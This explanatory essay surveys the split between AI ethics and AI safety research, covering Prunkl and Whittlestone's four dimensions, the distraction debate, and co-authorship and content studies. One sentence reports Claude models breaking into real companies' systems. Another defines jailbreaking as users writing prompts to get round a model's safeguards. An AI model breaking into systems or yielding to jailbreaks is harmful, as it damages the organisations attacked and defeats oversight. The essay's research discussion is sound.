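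For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. Executives do have a lot of influence over AI policy, but so have executives in the tobacco and energy industries, who usually played risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence from 2023 that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on it were still getting funding. They conclude that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported".

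That conclusion is reasonable given the evidence they had, which mostly shows that attention to present harms did not fall. Critics could answer that this attention would have risen faster if extinction had not been in the news, and neither side has a way to measure that. Swoboda and colleagues also grant that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias and toxic material from training data might be a priority for someone worried about current harms but look ineffective to someone worried about extinction. Two such people could describe their priorities accurately on all four dimensions and still have to compete for the same funding.

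It helps to separate judging a risk from the politics of talking about it. Judging a risk means asking how likely it is and how bad it would be. Ordinary risk managers do this for very different dangers at the same time. A chemical company can guard against spills this year while preparing for changes that threaten its whole business in 20 years, putting effort into each in proportion to the risk. By these measures, algorithmic bias is almost certain but less severe than extinction caused by AI, which is less likely but as severe as anything can be. Likelihood and severity resemble Prunkl and Whittlestone's certainty and extremity, so their terms suit this kind of discussion well.

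The politics of risk concerns who gains when people discuss a danger. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has described warnings about existential risk as a diversion by the same people who put large sums into AI companies. A better estimate of the probability of extinction would not answer her criticism. The same suspicion could extend to the paper by Swoboda and colleagues, since its second author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His employer may well affect who will listen to the paper's argument, though it has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

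Some critics think the two questions cannot be separated. They hold that risks are socially constructed, and that anyone who rates extinction alongside discrimination has already taken a political side. The linguist Emily Bender has said that those who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of people working on present harms. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and link longtermism to an ideology with roots in eugenics. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to be explicit about the assumptions behind their priorities, and these critics have been. But one of their assumptions is that the other side does not deserve their trust, and stating it openly is unlikely to reduce hostility.

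## Have AI ethics and AI safety come closer since?

AI ethics and AI safety have not come much closer, as far as anyone has measured. Researchers in the two fields still seldom write papers together or discuss one another's arguments, though they work on many of the same problems. Most of the evidence comes from two large studies, one of co-authorship and one of the papers' content. Neither tested whether Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper had any effect.

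### Who used the paper

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published its summary of the paper on 9 March 2020, about a month after the conference. It welcomed the paper for offering "concrete language and tools" for researchers to discuss each other's work. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue against relying on the near-term label, but their paper also helped to define it. When a reader of an online wiki was unsure what "near-term AI ethics" meant, the answer quoted their survey of how people used the phrase, and an editor expanded the entry.

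Neither case shows anyone sorting research by the four dimensions, and Whittlestone did not do so in later work either. In 2020 Whittlestone and Shahar Avin, a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote the essay that proposed studying effects 5 to 15 years away. It appeared in *Digital Future(s)*, a collection from the University of Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative. The essay adds a "mid-term" period but does not separate the capabilities of AI from its impacts, and it does not cite Whittlestone's earlier paper with Prunkl.

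Whittlestone's later chapter with Sam Clarke, *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022), is organised around five kinds of harm: conflict, vulnerability to attacks and accidents, concentrated power, damage to society's ability to solve problems, and loss of control to AI. Each part starts with existing systems, then covers what could follow as AI becomes more capable and widespread. The part on accidents, for example, starts with a vision system that reads a doctored stop sign as a yield sign, and goes on to the failure of several critical systems at once. The chapter thus covers both near-term and long-term issues without classifying them on Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions. Perhaps those dimensions are better for explaining why someone chose a topic than for organising what they found.

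Other researchers have cited the paper mainly as an attempt to reconcile AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, discuss it as an example of "critical bridging", their term for work that seeks common ground between the two fields while being open about where the fields disagree. They quote Prunkl and Whittlestone's hope of reducing "adversarial dynamics" but do not mention the paper's four dimensions.

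### Agreement without shared reasons

Their other example of critical bridging is a 2021 paper by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who wanted scholars to "converge and cooperate on selected mutually beneficial AI policy projects" while keeping their separate outlooks. Stix and Maas called this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a phrase from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that judges with incompatible theories of law can still agree on how to decide a case.

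Suppose a legislature is considering a law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. One researcher supports it because the reports would reveal discrimination, and another because they would give early warning of systems that escape control. They can both campaign for the law without agreeing on which danger is worse.

Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted researchers to state their reasons openly, whereas this approach lets them leave those reasons unstated. Both could be good advice in different settings. A funder choosing between research proposals needs to know why each one matters, while a coalition trying to pass a bill may be better off not asking its members why they support it. But the reasons will probably come up again when somebody has to define a "serious incident".

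*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* suggests agreeing on a procedure as another way to act despite disagreement. People who dislike a decision may still accept it if the process was open to public scrutiny, revision and appeal. The chapter adds that AI had no such process, since technology companies were making many of the important decisions in private.

In 2023, around the release of GPT-4, one writer worried about existential risk argued that people in AI ethics and AI safety should form a political coalition to slow down the few companies that could build and release powerful AI with almost no oversight. The coalition would use publicity, competition law and lawsuits. The writer considered earlier proposals, including those of Prunkl and Whittlestone and of Stix and Maas, too narrow because harms of every size came from these same companies. The writer was grouping problems by their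 cause, which is not one of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions.

Critics replied that the size of the danger matters a great deal, because if AI cannot cause extinction, its benefits may well outweigh its harms, and blocking progress in general would be a mistake. The writer answered that the appeal was only to people who already thought the risks too high, for whatever reason. Such people can protest together but may not be able to agree on a policy. Someone mainly worried about discrimination might accept a more powerful model once it had passed a fairness audit, while someone who feared extinction would not.

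### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller released their study of co-authorship in December 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a body set up to bring the two fields together.

They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to discard those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

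Roytburg and Miller labelled a paper "pure safety" if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, "pure ethics" if they all came from the ethics list, and "mixed" otherwise. They labelled authors the same way, based on all of their papers, and linked co-authors. They left out anyone with only one paper.

They found that 83.1% of the links stayed within one field. If authors had chosen partners without regard to field, the share would have been about half.

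The overall share of links that stay within a field is higher than the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) because a link between a safety author and an ethics author lowers both fields' figures but counts only once in the total. Suppose there are 100 such links. The separate figures then imply about 277 links inside safety and 214 inside ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, stay within a field.

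That arithmetic has no separate category for mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller can't have dropped them, because the figure would then have been 100%. Under their definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, since the shared paper would have made at least one of them mixed. They must have assigned the mixed authors to one field or the other by a rule they do not give.

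Their claim that over four in five collaborations join people "exclusively focused" on one field is therefore hard to reconcile with their own data. More likely, many of these people lean towards one field and usually work with others who lean the same way. The keywords also don't separate the fields cleanly, since "explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list. A researcher who helps rejected loan applicants understand a decision could count as "mixed" without ever having thought about loss of control.

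Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connections between the fields depend on very few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers and found that 58.0% of them ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. But the share was still 52.9% after they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of the concentration comes from the network having a few prolific authors. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the top 1%'s share to zero, but it did so with shuffled labels too.

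The evidence on distance is also mixed. Chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers.

Researchers do seem to tend to write with people in their own field, but it goes too far to describe two sealed communities joined by a handful of brokers. Co-authorship also doesn't capture other kinds of influence, since someone can change their mind by reading a rival's work without ever writing a paper with them. Roytburg and Miller do not cite Prunkl and Whittlestone, though they cite the 2025 paper on arguments against existential risk that Prunkl co-wrote.

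### How often they discuss each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of 3,555 papers dated up to July 2025. Kasirzadeh is the philosopher who proposed the accumulative hypothesis about existential risk. About half the papers are from AI ethics. This half contains every paper since 2018 from the field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, including Prunkl and Whittlestone's. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they built the other half from an existing collection and the output of 35 laboratories and researchers, including preprints.

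An OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measured how directly the paper discussed the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. The integration score measured how far it brought the concerns of both fields together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 3 and 4 as high, then sorted the papers into four groups by whether each score was high or low. They left out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

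| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

To check the model, they scored 272 papers themselves. These were all 172 that it had first put in one of the three small groups, plus 100 chosen at random from the large one. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its explanation and changed their own score if they found it convincing, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62.

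People who have just read the model's reasons can't check it independently, so the lower pair of figures is the better guide. The counts for the three small groups could be quite inaccurate. The 95.4% is more reliable, because even if twice as many papers belonged in the small groups, over 90% would still be disengaged.

Disengagement is less clearly a problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as "deliberate refusal" to address the tensions, but their scores can't distinguish refusal from having no reason to raise the subject. Many of these papers are narrow technical work, and a paper proposing a better fairness metric has no need to discuss loss of control.

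About 1.5% of ethics papers confront AI safety, while 0.3% of safety papers confront AI ethics. Safety papers are more likely to bridge the two fields, at 2.1% against 1.2%. One ethics paper argues that AI has to work before it can work too well, and calls worries about loss of control "an extremely premature set of concerns".

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observe that much of the confrontation is about how capable AI can become, and less about moral values. This is encouraging for Prunkl and Whittlestone, who wanted researchers to identify their factual disagreements, because evidence can settle those. Some evidence came a year after the sample ends, when Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. This makes it harder to dismiss worries about AI's capabilities as premature.

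### Shared problems, separate work

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found plenty of overlap in subject matter. Researchers in both fields study how to explain a model's behaviour, whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, how systems behave on unfamiliar data, and how people misuse AI. But the two groups tend to want different things from the answers. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that helps someone challenge an automated decision, while a safety researcher may want one that helps engineers monitor and control the model.

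The two fields overlap most directly on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% of both bridging and confronting papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Bridging papers typically apply a safety technique, such as training a model on human preferences, to the ethical question of whose preferences should count. Confronting papers express doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target.

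By contrast, the two fields have almost no contact on technical robustness. About 20% of disengaged papers are about making models resist attacks and unusual inputs, but none of the 59 bridging papers are.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list five openings for joint work:

- what evaluations of AI can and cannot prove
- safeguards that interfere with one another
- the security and accessibility of models that anyone can download
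- the safety of many AI systems acting together
- public oversight of competition between developers

The case for joint work on safeguards is especially good. Earlier research found that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models could bias them against marginalised groups. A team that tested for only toxicity or only bias would miss either the new harm or the improvement. Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark that would detect this sort of conflict by requiring a model both to treat groups fairly and to resist jailbreaking, in which users write prompts to get around its safeguards.

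Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with shared problems because it may be neither possible nor desirable to unite the communities or their moral outlooks. The two fields have different priorities and funding sources, and each could lose useful ideas in a forced merger. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also say that uniting the people would first require studying them through fieldwork, which the two did not do. Prunkl and Whittlestone gave more weight to mutual understanding, which they hoped conferences and journals would encourage.

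Starting with problems is more practical, since two people can test the same safeguard without agreeing about future generations. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also expect shared problems to draw the communities together eventually, and their own results give some reason to doubt this. The fields already share many problems, yet researchers in each still ignore the other side's arguments in nearly all their papers. Conferences alone may not change this either, since Roytburg and Miller point out that even the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks in its calls for papers.

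### Did the paper make a difference?

One result does suggest that the fields are converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software that represents each paper's title and abstract as a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and compared the two fields year by year. The fields became more alike over time, mostly because safety papers moved towards ethics papers. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some of the recent change may be due to researchers' increasing use of AI writing tools, which make their prose more alike.

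Even if the convergence is real, nothing connects it to Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper. ChatGPT appeared in the same period and gave both fields the same systems to study. The other measurements cannot show a change over time, because Roytburg and Miller pooled papers from 2020 to 2025, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not break down their four groups by year.

Both studies also measure a different division from the one the paper criticised. Jailbreaking is a safety topic that concerns current systems and immediate effects, and a study of how algorithms will change inequality over 50 years would be ethics research with a long horizon. Researchers could also stop using the terms "near-term" and "long-term" without writing more papers together.

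AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) still contrasts long-term risks with immediate impacts, and argues that focusing on the first can look neutral while directing attention away from the second. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who cite Prunkl and Whittlestone, describe the divide between AI ethics and AI safety as often a proxy for tension between "present-day harms" and "long-term risks". They do not specify whether "long-term" refers to the technology or to its effects, although this is the first thing Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to do. A fair test of the paper's influence would compare how often authors made this clear before 2020 with how often they do now.
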